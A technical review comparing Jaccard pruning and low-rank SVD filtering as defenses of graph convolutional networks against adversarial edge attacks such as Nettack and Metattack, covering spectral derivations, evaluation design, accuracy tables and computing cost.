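If $\sigma_r$ were 5, the filter would handle targets with up to 22 edges. A lower rank gives a larger $\sigma_r$, so the filter handles targets with more edges.

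What remains is to estimate how many nodes have too many edges. Entezari and colleagues fit a power law to the degrees, $\Pr(X=d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$, between a minimum degree $d_{\min}$ and the graph's maximum $d_{\max}$. They estimate the exponent from the set $D$ of node degrees that are at least $d_{\min}$:

$$\alpha \approx 1 + |D|\left(\sum_{d_i\in D}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right)^{-1}.$$

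The share of nodes with degree $d$ or more is then

$$\Pr(X\ge d) \approx \frac{\zeta(\alpha,d)-\zeta(\alpha,d_{\max}+1)}{\zeta(\alpha,d_{\min})-\zeta(\alpha,d_{\max}+1)},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha,x)=\sum_{k\ge0}(k+x)^{-\alpha}$ is the Hurwitz zeta function, a way of adding up the tail of the power law. The rank should be such that $\Pr(X\ge\sigma_r^2)$ falls below a small threshold.

At $r=10$ this probability is 0.0013 for CiteSeer, 0.0019 for Cora-ML and 0.0037 for PolBlogs. Taken at face value, these probabilities correspond to about three to five nodes in each graph. Entezari and colleagues conclude that the filter removes the attack with very high probability. Their formula omits targets with degrees between $\sigma_r^2-2$ and $\sigma_r^2$, which also fail the condition, but including them would probably change the results only slightly.

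These probabilities apply only to rank 10 and to direct attacks on a single node. At rank 50, $\sigma_r$ is smaller and more nodes fail the condition. A global attacker with 250 edges could scatter them so that no two share a node, which gives $\delta A$ a leading singular value of 1. Or the attacker could link each of 15 papers to each of 16 others, which takes 240 edges and gives $\sqrt{240}\approx15.5$. The degree of any particular target doesn't limit this value.

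In experiments by Entezari and colleagues, Nettack still considerably reduced the accuracy of a GCN with the filter on all three graphs. If the argument were right, the GCN should have been nearly as accurate on the attacked graphs as on the clean ones.

### Why a small attack can survive

The derivation compares a singular value of $\delta A$ with a singular value of $A$. But the defender has only the sum of these matrices, $A' = A+\delta A$, so the filter computes the SVD of $A'$. The SVD of a sum is not the sum of the SVDs, so the changes don't appear as separate components that the filter can keep or drop. They slightly alter all of the singular components, including the leading ones.

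Shah and colleagues could compare the two directly because they assumed that the fake accounts and their customers had no links to the rest of the graph. When a graph is made of disconnected parts, its singular values are those of the individual parts. Nettack's false edges, in contrast, connect the target to nodes that already have neighbours, and the target has neighbours of its own.

The target's $d$ genuine edges also form a star, with singular value $\sqrt d$, which is smaller than the $\sqrt{d+2}$ of the false edges' star. Any filter that removed the false edges because their star's singular value was too small would therefore remove the genuine ones too.

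A low-rank filter can delete genuine edges from a graph that nobody has attacked. Suppose paper H has 25 neighbours, the target T has 2, and another paper U also has 2. None of these neighbours has any other edge. The nonzero singular values of the adjacency matrix are 5 and 5 for H's star and $\sqrt2$ four times for the other two stars. A rank-2 approximation keeps H's star exactly and deletes every other edge, including both of T's.

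Now an attacker adds an edge between T and U. T and U, with their neighbours, form one component with singular values 2, 2, 1 and 1. All four are below 5, so truncation deletes the false edge and, as before, T's genuine edges. The filter stops the attack, but only by cutting T off from the graph, so the network classifies T from T's own words.

If the attacker links T to H instead, the singular values hardly change. To find them, write $h$ and $t$ for the values of an eigenvector at H and T, $a$ for its value at each of H's neighbours other than T, and $b$ for its value at each of T's two genuine neighbours. Multiplying by the adjacency matrix gives

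$$\lambda a = h,\quad \lambda h = 25a+t,\quad \lambda t = h+2b,\quad \lambda b = t.$$

Eliminating $a$ and $b$ leaves $(\lambda^2-25)(\lambda^2-2)=\lambda^2$, or $\lambda^4-28\lambda^2+50=0$. The solutions are $\lambda^2 = 14\pm\sqrt{146}$, so the singular values of this component are 5.107 (twice) and 1.385 (twice). Before the attack they were 5 and 1.414, so each changed by about 2 percent.

The rank-2 approximation keeps the two patterns with singular value 5.107. Scaled to length 1, the leading eigenvector has $h\approx0.706$, $t\approx0.150$ and $b\approx0.029$. The pattern with the negative eigenvalue is the same apart from some signs, and the two together give the edge between T and H a weight of

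$$2\lambda ht \approx 2\times5.107\times0.706\times0.150 \approx 1.08.$$

The filter reduces T's genuine edges to $2\lambda tb\approx0.045$ each, which nearly removes them, and slightly strengthens the false edge.

The GCN then adds self-loops and normalises by degree. The table compares each node's weight in T's average with and without the filter.

| Node in T's average | Entry after rank-2 truncation | GCN weight without the filter | GCN weight with the filter |
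|---|---|---|---|
| H, through the false edge | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Each of the two genuine neighbours | 0.045 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| T itself, through the self-loop | 1 (added afterwards) | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Without the filter, the two genuine neighbours together have about seven times H's weight, but with it H has more than three times theirs. T's own words still count for the most, so this one edge might not change the prediction. But Nettack's budget for a paper with two neighbours is four changes, and a real graph has more than one hub, so the attack could connect T to several.

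GreatX has an option that sets the remaining entries to one. This would restore T's genuine edges to full weight, since their current weight of 0.045 is above the cut-off of 0.01. It would also keep the false edge and link T's two neighbours to all 25 of H's, because truncation has given each of those pairs a weight of about 0.041.

### Which edges get through

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. Each row of the adjacency matrix is a point in a space with one axis per node, and truncation projects these points onto the subspace that the $r$ leading singular vectors span. Adding an edge from $i$ to $j$ moves the point for $i$ one step along axis $j$. The share of that step that survives is

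$$P_{jj} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k(j)^2,$$

where $v_k(j)$ is the entry for node $j$ in the $k$-th leading vector. An edge changes both rows, so they average the two scores, $W_{ij}=(P_{ii}+P_{jj})/2$, to estimate how much of it survives.

In the clean example graph, H has a score of 1, T and U have 0, and each of H's neighbours has 0.04. The estimate is therefore 0 for the edge between T and U, which is exact, and 0.5 for the edge between T and H, whose true weight is 1.08. The second estimate is too low because it holds the singular vectors fixed, but the new edge pulls the leading vectors towards T. Mujkanovic and colleagues mention this effect, noting that a change along the leading vectors should strengthen them.

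The scores $P_{jj}$ of all the nodes add up to exactly $r$. On the 2,485-node graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues use, the average score is 0.004 at rank 10 and 0.02 at rank 50. At rank 10, no more than 20 nodes can have a score of 0.5 or higher. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the leading vectors usually have only a few large entries, so a small number of nodes hold most of the total. These nodes are probably hubs, because the stars around hubs have large singular values. The defense collapsed under attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed with knowledge of the filter, and connecting to high-degree nodes worked particularly well.

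Shah and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2014, when they measured how well a low-rank approximation reproduced each account's links in a Twitter graph with 41.7 million users. Accounts whose links were reproduced unusually well for their number tended to have many links to popular accounts. They also warned that an attacker who knows the rank can keep an attack out of the leading components. On that graph the 50th singular value was about 960, so 960 fake accounts could each follow the same 960 customers without appearing in any of the top 50 components. This hides the attack from a fraud detector, but it helps GCN-SVD, because an attack that is absent from the leading components is also absent from the rebuilt graph. An attacker trying to get past GCN-SVD therefore needs the false edges to show up in the leading components, and linking to a hub is a simple way to do that.

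Nettack's surrogate model uses the GCN's degree normalisation, which favours low-degree neighbours over hubs. With everything else equal, a neighbour with 2 edges influences the target three times as strongly as one with 26. An attack on an undefended GCN should therefore tend to choose low-degree neighbours, and truncation removes edges to those nodes most thoroughly. On this reading, the small singular values in Entezari and colleagues' plot partly reflect Nettack's preference for low-degree neighbours. The attack budget alone doesn't prevent an attacker from choosing hubs.

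Nettack's constraint on the degree distribution probably doesn't stop an attacker from picking hubs as neighbours either. The power-law fit depends on the degrees only through the number of nodes with degree at least $d_{\min}$ and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. Raising a hub's degree from 25 to 26 adds 0.04 to that sum, while raising another paper's degree from 2 to 3 adds 0.41, so by this measure a new edge to a hub disturbs the distribution less. Entezari and colleagues nevertheless argue that any attack that preserves the degree distribution must be high-rank. Their evidence is that LowBlow, their low-rank modification of Nettack, became high-rank when they allowed it only edges that preserved the distribution. That result doesn't cover an attacker who simply picks hubs as neighbours.

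## The original tests against attacks that ignore the defense

Wu et al. and Entezari et al. tested their filters in nearly the same way, using a design from Zügner et al. They directly attacked 40 nodes, of which ten had high scores or margins, ten had low ones and 20 were chosen at random. They then cleaned the altered graph, trained a new GCN on it and counted how many of the 40 nodes it classified correctly. Both groups used the labels of 10 percent of the nodes for training and another 10 percent for validation, and left the other 80 percent for the GCN to classify.

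Entezari and colleagues repeated the procedure on five random splits of each graph, for a total of 200 targets per graph. Wu and colleagues report accuracies that are all multiples of 1/40, which suggests they used a single set of 40 targets.

### Jaccard pruning against four attacks

Wu and colleagues tested the filter against FGSM, JSMA, Nettack and their own IG-JSMA. IG-JSMA uses averaged gradients to rank every possible edge and word flip by how much it should lower the score of the currently predicted class. It then makes the highest-ranked flips until the budget runs out. Unlike Nettack, it does not recompute the ranking after each flip.

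On undefended networks, IG-JSMA was slightly stronger than JSMA. In a separate test on 100 random nodes per graph, JSMA left 4 percent of them correctly classified on Cora and 6 percent on CiteSeer, while IG-JSMA left none on Cora and 1 percent on CiteSeer.

The table gives the results for the 40 targets with and without the filter, which deleted only edges with a Jaccard similarity of 0. The caption in Wu and colleagues' paper calls the accuracies "error rates", which must be a mistake, because the figures rise with the margins.

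| Graph | Attack | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter | Margin, no filter | Margin, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | FGSM | 0.025 | 0.625 | −0.833 ± 0.210 | 0.299 ± 0.741 |
| Cora | JSMA | 0 | 0.775 | −0.828 ± 0.225 | 0.419 ± 0.567 |
| Cora | Nettack | 0.025 | 0.600 | −0.839 ± 0.343 | 0.242 ± 0.728 |
| Cora | IG-JSMA | 0 | 0.750 | −0.897 ± 0.114 | 0.397 ± 0.553 |
| CiteSeer | FGSM | 0.025 | 0.825 | −0.777 ± 0.279 | 0.451 ± 0.489 |
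| CiteSeer | JSMA | 0.05 | 0.775 | −0.806 ± 0.186 | 0.501 ± 0.531 |
| CiteSeer | Nettack | 0.025 | 0.775 | −0.787 ± 0.332 | 0.421 ± 0.468 |
| CiteSeer | IG-JSMA | 0.025 | 0.800 | −0.876 ± 0.186 | 0.495 ± 0.507 |

The GCN classified at most two of the 40 targets correctly without the filter and between 24 and 33 with it. The filter only deletes edges between papers that share no words, so most of these attacks' damage must have depended on such edges. Wu and colleagues had illustrated the pattern on Cora, and the CiteSeer rows show that the filter also works on a second graph, though against the same four attacks.

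The differences between attacks are harder to interpret. With 40 targets, each one changes accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If the targets were a random sample, 24 correct would be compatible with a true rate of about 45 to 74 percent. That range is narrow enough to rule out chance as the reason for a jump from 1 to 24, but too wide to rank the attacks. Still, IG-JSMA produced the lowest margins against the undefended GCN on both graphs but never against the filtered one, so an attack's strength against an undefended model may be a poor guide to its strength against a filter.

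The recovery was also less even than it looks from the accuracies. Wu and colleagues compute the classification margin from probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Before the attacks, the Cora targets had a margin of 0.693 ± 0.340. After Nettack and the filter, the mean was 0.242 and the spread was about twice as large, so many targets had returned close to their old margins while others were still misclassified by a wide margin.

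Wu and colleagues argue that the remaining errors matter less because the GCN makes them with much lower confidence, so a person checking doubtful predictions would be more likely to catch them. Their evidence is the rise in the average margin, which includes the 24 targets that recovered. If the ± figure is the standard deviation over the 40 targets, the 16 misclassified ones must have had an average margin between about −0.65 and −0.42. (The gap $g$ between the averages of the two groups contributes $0.6\times0.4\times g^2$ to the variance, so $g$ is at most 1.49, which gives −0.65. The other limit follows because the square of a number between −1 and 1 is never larger than its absolute value.) The errors were therefore less confident than the −0.84 average without the filter, but even a margin of −0.42 could mean 20 percent for the true topic and 62 percent for a wrong one, so a reviewer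 who checked only close calls would miss many of them.

Wu and colleagues don't give the attack budget for these tests. If it was smaller than Nettack's default of the target's degree plus 2, the filter had fewer changes to undo.

### The rank-10 filter against Nettack

Entezari and colleagues tested their SVD filter against only Nettack and LowBlow, an attack they built to get past the filter. Nettack could change both edges and words, and its budget grew with the target's degree. Of the four ranks they tried, rank 10 gave the best results on all three graphs.

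The table gives the fraction of targets classified correctly after Nettack. The last column is for t-PINE, which Entezari and colleagues tested alongside the filter.

| Graph | Undefended GCN | GCN with the rank-10 filter | t-PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Cora-ML | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| PolBlogs | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Two other tables in the same paper give 0.06 instead of 0.09 for the undefended GCN on PolBlogs. Entezari and colleagues may have copied the 0.06 from Zügner and colleagues, who had reported it for the same graph. The difference is too small to affect the result.

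The paper's abstract reports that the defense cuts Nettack's success rate on CiteSeer from 98 to 36 percent. These figures are 1 minus the accuracy on the attacked targets, which was 0.02 without the defense and 0.64 with it. The same calculation gives defended rates of 41 percent on Cora-ML and 38 percent on PolBlogs, so CiteSeer is the most favourable of the three graphs. But the calculation counts every misclassified target as a success for the attacker. The filtered GCN misclassified a fifth of the CiteSeer targets even without an attack, so perhaps 16 of the 36 points are due to Nettack.

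Entezari and colleagues chose the rank that worked best against Nettack and then reported the accuracy against Nettack at that rank. This makes the results look somewhat better than a defender could expect, because a defender would have to choose the rank without knowing the attack. The bias is probably small, since they tried only four ranks. The Jaccard threshold of 0 needed no such tuning.

It is also less clear why the rank-10 filter helps. Truncation can weaken genuine edges as well as false ones, so some recovered targets may be papers that would have been classified correctly from their words alone. A network that ignores edges would have been a useful comparison, since no edge attack can affect it, but neither founding paper includes one. This explanation cannot apply to PolBlogs because the dataset has no word features, so the 0.62 there must come from the links that survive truncation.

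t-PINE is an existing method that turns each node into a short list of numbers, which a classifier then uses. It computes them by factoring two matrices together, the adjacency matrix and a matrix that connects each node to the nodes with the most similar features. Because the lists are short, the factorisation is low-rank by design, and Entezari and colleagues wanted to know whether this alone would protect it. On the two citation graphs it did, with losses of only 2 and 4 points. On PolBlogs, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.30. Entezari and colleagues suggest that this is because blogs have more links than papers, so the budget there was larger. Whatever the reason, a low-rank representation didn't guarantee protection even against Nettack, which attacks a quite different model.

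### What 40 targets can measure

Both sets of accuracies are hard to apply to a whole graph because half of the 40 targets were chosen for their extreme margins, and these probably behave differently from typical papers. If 24 of the 40 are classified correctly, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 20 random targets could be correct, depending on how many of the others are.

Later work has kept the design anyway. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), which studies attacks that add fake nodes, uses 800 targets in the same proportions: 200 with the highest margins, 200 with the lowest and 400 at random. It warns that accuracy on these targets may differ from ordinary test accuracy even before an attack. The larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't change how the targets are selected.

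Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, criticise the design for including too few high-degree nodes. Their own tests used 50 targets: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the highest margin and the lowest margin, plus ten chosen at random. Adding degree as a criterion reduced the success of attacks on undefended networks by 9.8 percent on average. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks, including Nettack, caused 88 percent of the nodes with one edge to be misclassified, compared with 61 percent of those with five and 31 percent of those with ten.

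This criticism applies only partly to the original papers. Ngo and colleagues gave every target the same budget, from one to five changes, so well-connected nodes resisted attack better. Nettack's default budget grows with a node's degree, and under that budget even nodes with more than 100 edges were rarely classified correctly. So weakly connected targets alone don't explain the near-zero accuracies of the undefended GCN in the tests by Entezari and colleagues.

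The lack of high-degree targets matters more for the filtered GCN. Entezari and colleagues' argument implies that the rank-10 filter should fail for nodes whose degree is too high, and they estimate that each graph has only a handful of these. Twenty random draws would usually miss all of them, so the test contains few of the cases where the theory predicts failure. Mujkanovic and colleagues later avoided this problem by choosing targets by degree. For each of five splits, they chose 20 targets in each of six groups, ranging from nodes with one edge to nodes with 15–25 edges, and tried budgets of up to twice the target's degree.

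A more recent comparison suggests how much the size of the gains depends on the set-up. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) reports accuracy after Nettack for both filters:

| Graph | Undefended GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 57.8% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| CiteSeer | 52.4% | 74.6% | 72.1% |
| PubMed | 66.7% | 80.1% | 85.5% |
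| PolBlogs | 92.6% | 95.4% | not tested |

Both filters still help, but they add 17 to 22 points on Cora and CiteSeer, while the founding papers reported gains of about 58 to 75 points against Nettack on their citation graphs. Most of the difference comes from the undefended GCN, which still classified more than half of its targets correctly here but almost none in the founding tests. A smaller attack budget or better-connected targets would have this effect. On PolBlogs, Nettack did so little damage that the filter had little accuracy to recover.

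### Attacks computed on an undefended model

The attacks in the table for Jaccard pruning, and the Nettack attacks that Entezari and colleagues ran on two models, were all designed without a defense in mind. They are guided by undefended models, in which an edge between papers with no words in common uses one unit of the attack budget and does its full damage. If the filter then deletes the edge, that unit is wasted. At node 200 in Cora, for example, pruning leaves only one of Nettack's three changes.

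The attacks used much of their budget on edges that the filter removes, so the accuracies with the filter reflect only the rest of the attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could use the whole budget on edges that it keeps.

This also weakens the claim that the Jaccard filter is "attack-independent". Wu and colleagues make this claim cautiously, writing that the results show "to some degree" that all the attacks seek similar edges and that the defense doesn't depend on the attack. But if all four attacks seek similar edges, beating all four is not much more informative than beating one. An independent test would need an attack with some reason to choose different edges.

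Entezari and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from less evidence. They say their defense can largely eliminate unnoticeable attacks on graphs in general, but they tested it only against Nettack and their own modification of Nettack.

Mujkanovic and colleagues write that tests against attacks that ignore the defense show only how well it suppresses "a narrow subset of input perturbations". They also concede that such attacks matter in practice, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. An attacker could plausibly run Nettack's published code unmodified, and the original tests are good evidence that both filters reduce the damage it would do.

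Testing the Jaccard filter against an attacker that knew about it would have taken little extra work. Nettack already checks every candidate edge against its constraint on the degree distribution before scoring it. Wu and colleagues could have also required that the two papers joined by the edge share at least one word, then measured how much damage the attack still did.

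## Accuracy and computing cost on unattacked citation graphs

A defender usually can't tell whether anyone has tampered with a graph, so both filters also run on clean graphs, where every edge they remove is genuine. The possible loss of accuracy depends on how much the edges contribute. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* includes a useful baseline, a GCN with no edges, which classifies each node from its own features alone.

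| Graph | GCN with all edges | GCN with no edges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.50% | 62.12% | 21.38 |
| CiteSeer | 71.96% | 63.75% | 8.21 |
| PolBlogs | 95.69% | 51.79% | 43.90 |
| PubMed | 87.19% | 84.14% | 3.05 |

Blogs in PolBlogs have no word features, so without links the network does little better than random guessing. On PubMed the links add only 3 percentage points of accuracy, probably because these networks trained on 10 percent of the nodes. That is almost 2,000 labelled papers, enough to learn the three topics from words alone.

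Jaccard pruning loses accuracy when it deletes useful citations. Cora's dictionary is small, so a paper can cite another on the same topic even though they share no listed words. Deleting that edge removes a neighbour whose words pointed to the right topic. But about a fifth of Cora's edges join papers on different topics, and deleting those tends to help. The net effect can be a gain or a loss, and it should be small if the filter deletes few edges.

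Truncation changes far more of the graph than Jaccard pruning does, because it nearly erases the edges of low-degree nodes. The average paper in Cora's largest component has only about four edges, so the GCN classifies many papers almost entirely from their own words. Truncation is better suited to PolBlogs, where the average blog has 27 links.

### The founding figures

Wu and colleagues reported that the Jaccard filter, at a threshold of 0, barely changed accuracy, which went from 80.9 ± 0.6 to 80.7 ± 0.7 percent on Cora and from 69.5 ± 0.7 to 69.6 ± 0.8 percent on CiteSeer. But they left out every run with accuracy at or below 75 percent on Cora and 65 percent on CiteSeer, because of "the high variance".

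Those cut-offs lie about ten and six standard deviations below the averages, so the discarded runs were probably training failures. But Wu and colleagues don't report how many runs they discarded with and without the filter. If one in ten runs with the filter had collapsed to 70 percent accuracy and none without it had, the true average with the filter would be 79.6 percent, and the filter would lower accuracy by 1.3 points instead of 0.2.

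Entezari and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on the 200 nodes per graph that they also attacked. With the rank-10 filter, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80 on CiteSeer, from 0.82 to 0.76 on Cora-ML and from 0.90 to 0.84 on PolBlogs. That is a net loss of about 6 correctly classified nodes on CiteSeer and 12 on each of the other two graphs.

These losses may be larger or smaller than the losses on a whole test set. Half of the targets were nodes that an undefended network had already classified correctly, which favours the undefended GCN in the comparison. But half of those nodes had the highest margins, and such nodes are likely to stay correct under almost any method.

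### Independent measurements

Zhang and Ma (2020) ran both filters on whole test sets in *DefenseVGAE*, a paper on a different defense. They kept the settings from the filters' original papers, which presumably means rank 10 for GCN-SVD. For Cora and CiteSeer, they used the split used by Kipf and Welling, apparently the one with 20 labelled papers per topic.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD |
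|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4% | 78.3% | 64.2% |
| CiteSeer | 68.1% | 68.5% | 59.4% |
| PolBlogs | 95.71% | not applicable | 93.87% |

GCN-SVD lost 16 points of accuracy on Cora, compared with the 6 points that Entezari and colleagues found on their Cora-ML targets. Part of the gap may arise because, with so few labelled papers, a network has less chance to learn the topics from words alone, so losing edges lowers accuracy more. Zhang and Ma considered the loss so large that they left GCN-SVD out of their attack tests on the two citation graphs. They kept it for PolBlogs, where it lost less than 2 points.

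More recent work shows the same pattern. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* compares the methods on five unattacked graphs. On four of them, GCN-SVD was 1.0 to 5.5 points less accurate than the plain GCN. GCN-Jaccard stayed within a point of the plain GCN on three of the four graphs where it could run. On the fifth graph, the plain GCN reached only 56 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for GCN-SVD and 74 percent for GCN-Jaccard, so some graphs apparently have edges that hurt a GCN even without an attack.

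On graphs with low homophily, genuine neighbours are often dissimilar, so the similarity filter deletes the edges between them along with the false ones. Deng and colleagues raise this objection to GCN-Jaccard and test their own defense on two such graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, which have homophily scores of 0.23 and 0.22.

### Raising the threshold or lowering the rank

A stricter filter removes more false edges and more genuine ones. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, tested two settings of each filter on Cora. They used a GCN without the ReLU, much like Nettack's surrogate. Without a filter, this GCN reached 86.9 percent accuracy on the clean graph.

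Kohli and Sikdar also attacked each version after training by adding fake papers to the graph, at 1, 5 and 10 percent of the number of real ones. The attack spreads its budget over many links with small fractional weights and doesn't take the filters into account. In the table, accuracy after the attack is clean accuracy minus the drop they report. The fake papers had words copied from random real papers, except in the first row, where they had none.

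| Filter | Clean | 27 fake papers | 135 fake papers | 270 fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 86.2% | 45.3% | 28.2% |
| Jaccard, threshold 0.01 | 86.1% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 48.3% |
| Jaccard, threshold 0.05 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| SVD, rank 200 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 48.4% | 28.8% |
| SVD, rank 20 | 75.8% | 64.0% | 40.9% | 28.8% |

Raising the Jaccard pruning threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on the clean graph, but improves it by 4 points against 135 fake papers and by more than 31 points against 270.

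Lowering the rank from 200 to 20 reduced accuracy on the clean graph by 8 points and did not improve it at any size of attack. With 27 fake papers, both truncated networks were less accurate than the unfiltered one. This fits the spectral explanation that truncation can strengthen false edges while weakening genuine ones. In the tests by Entezari and colleagues, a low rank worked best only against Nettack.

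Measurements from three papers, put side by side, show how the cost of truncation on Cora grows as the rank falls:

| Rank | Without truncation | With truncation | Loss | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.9% | 83.7% | 3.2 | Kohli and Sikdar |
| 50 | 81.4% | 73.9% | 7.5 | Deng and colleagues |
| 20 | 86.9% | 75.8% | 11.1 | Kohli and Sikdar |
| 10 (presumably) | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.2 | Zhang and Ma |

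The networks and the numbers of labelled papers differ between rows, so the exact gaps between them mean little. The order is still as expected, and it agrees with the single sweep over ranks that Deng and colleagues ran.

The reported accuracy losses for Jaccard pruning vary more. The loss on Cora was 0.2 points for Wu and colleagues at a threshold of 0, 0.8 for Kohli and Sikdar at 0.01, and 2.1 for Zhang and Ma, who presumably used 0. Both thresholds delete almost the same edges, so the differences must come from the data splits, the networks and perhaps the discarded runs. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than a loss of 0 to 2 points.

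### When a filter starts to pay off

Whether a filter is worth using depends on how much tampering the defender expects. The Pro-GNN paper, *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, reports the accuracy of both filters, averaged over ten runs, after Metattack changed between 0 and 25 percent of the edges.

| Graph | Network | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
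| Cora | GCN | 83.50 | 76.55 | 70.39 | 65.10 | 59.56 | 47.53 |
| | GCN-Jaccard | 82.05 | 79.13 | 75.16 | 71.03 | 65.71 | 60.82 |
| | GCN-SVD | 80.63 | 78.39 | 71.47 | 66.69 | 58.94 | 52.06 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 71.96 | 70.88 | 67.55 | 64.52 | 62.03 | 56.94 |
| | GCN-Jaccard | 72.10 | 70.51 | 69.54 | 65.95 | 59.30 | 59.89 |
| | GCN-SVD | 70.65 | 68.84 | 68.87 | 63.26 | 58.55 | 57.18 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 95.69 | 73.07 | 70.72 | 64.96 | 51.27 | 49.23 |
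| | GCN-SVD | 95.31 | 89.09 | 81.24 | 68.10 | 57.33 | 48.66 |
| PubMed | GCN | 87.19 | 83.09 | 81.21 | 78.66 | 77.35 | 75.50 |
| | GCN-Jaccard | 87.06 | 86.39 | 85.70 | 84.76 | 83.88 | 83.66 |
| | GCN-SVD | 83.44 | 83.41 | 83.27 | 83.10 | 83.01 | 82.72 |

The break-even point is the share of changed edges at which a filtered GCN first overtakes the undefended one. If the filter costs $c$ points on the clean graph and gains $g$ points at 5 percent, and accuracy changes in a straight line between the two, the break-even point is

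$$5\% \times \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

On Cora, Jaccard pruning lowers accuracy by 1.45 points on the clean graph and raises it by 2.58 points at a 5 percent perturbation rate. By linear interpolation, accuracy is the same with and without pruning at 1.8 percent, or about 91 of the 5,069 edges. If pruning still lowers accuracy at 5 percent, the same interpolation applies between 5 percent and the next rate tested.

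Once an attack has changed enough edges, the filtered GCN also becomes less accurate than a GCN with no edges. The last column of the next table gives the share of changed edges beyond which this happens.

| Graph | Filter | Clean cost (points) | First beats the plain GCN at | Falls below the GCN with no edges at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Jaccard | 1.45 | 1.8% | 24% |
| Cora | SVD | 2.87 | 3.0% | 18% |
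| CiteSeer | Jaccard | −0.14 | 0%, but with no steady lead | 17% |
| CiteSeer | SVD | 1.31 | 8.0% | 15% |
| PolBlogs | SVD | 0.38 | 0.1% | 23% |
| PubMed | Jaccard | 0.13 | 0.2% | 19% |
| PubMed | SVD | 3.75 | 4.6% | 0% |

On PolBlogs, truncation improves accuracy once about 20 links have been changed. On CiteSeer, neither filter has a reliable advantage. GCN-Jaccard is less accurate than the plain GCN at the 5 and 20 percent levels and more accurate at the others, and GCN-SVD loses its lead again at 15 percent. Some of these gaps are within the noise, because the plain GCN's accuracy at 20 percent has a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

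On PubMed, the accuracy of GCN-SVD falls only from 83.44 percent on the clean graph to 82.72 percent when a quarter of the edges are changed. The GCN with no edges scores 84.14 percent regardless of the attack. GCN-SVD is less accurate than that at every attack level, even on the clean graph, so its stability probably comes from making little use of the edges.

Zhang and Ma ran Metattack at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, so their figures can be used to check the straight-line assumption. On Cora, GCN-Jaccard was 1.0 point behind the plain GCN at 1 percent and 1.7 points ahead at 2 percent, which puts the break-even point at about 1.4 percent. On PolBlogs, GCN-SVD was already almost 10 points ahead at 1 percent. Both results are close to those in the table, despite the different data splits.

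A defender who doesn't know whether a graph has been attacked can use the same quantities to decide whether to filter it. If an attack would change 5 percent of the edges, a filter raises average accuracy when the probability of that attack is above $c/(c+g)$. For Jaccard pruning this threshold is 36 percent on Cora and 4 percent on PubMed. For truncation it is 61 percent on Cora, 92 percent on PubMed and 2 percent on PolBlogs. On CiteSeer neither filter helps against such an attack, so neither raises average accuracy at any probability.

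These calculations probably overstate the filters' benefit in two ways. The Pro-GNN experiments tuned each method's threshold or rank on validation nodes, so the clean-graph results may reflect milder settings than the results under attack. A defender who fixed a strict setting in advance would lose more accuracy on a clean graph. Metattack also computes its changes without accounting for either filter. An attacker who knew about the filter would do more damage to the filtered network, which would raise the break-even point.

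Jaccard pruning seems less worthwhile on two much larger graphs. Deng and colleagues tested it on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers and 1.17 million edges, and ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million products and 61.9 million edges. Without an attack, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70.74 to 67.77 percent on ogbn-arxiv and from 75.68 to 72.95 percent on ogbn-products. Under GR-BCD, an attack designed for large graphs, with a budget of 25 percent, the filtered GCN was 1.1 points ahead on ogbn-arxiv. Linear interpolation puts the break-even budget there at about 18 percent. On ogbn-products, the filtered GCN was 3.8 points behind at a budget of 25 percent and still behind at 50 percent.

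The features may be part of the reason. Papers in ogbn-arxiv have 128 numeric features instead of word lists, so Jaccard similarity doesn't really apply to them. Deng and colleagues took their filter settings from the DeepRobust library. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a Jaccard threshold of 0.01 on graphs with binary features, but a cosine measure with a threshold of 0.4 on ogbn-arxiv.

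### Memory and running time

Jaccard pruning adds little to training time on small citation graphs. Wu and colleagues measured 7.52 extra seconds on Cora and 3.79 on CiteSeer with unoptimised Python code. At the Cora rate of about 1.4 milliseconds per edge, pruning would take 27 minutes on ogbn-arxiv and about a day on ogbn-products, using a single processor. The pruned graph has fewer edges, so training on it is no slower.

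Truncation is also quick on small graphs. In *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023) report that GCN-SVD took 65.0 seconds on Cora. Training took 58.9 of those seconds, so the decomposition and other preparation took about 6. Pro-GNN, which has to process the singular values at every training step, took 67,050 seconds (more than 18 hours).

Memory is the bigger problem. The truncated matrix has almost no zeros, so standard code stores a number for every pair of nodes. With 32-bit numbers, the matrix for a graph with $n$ nodes takes $4n^2$ bytes. The last column of the table gives the memory for an ordinary edge list, which stores each edge in both directions at 20 bytes per entry.

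| Graph | Nodes | Dense matrix | Edge list |
|---|---|---|---|
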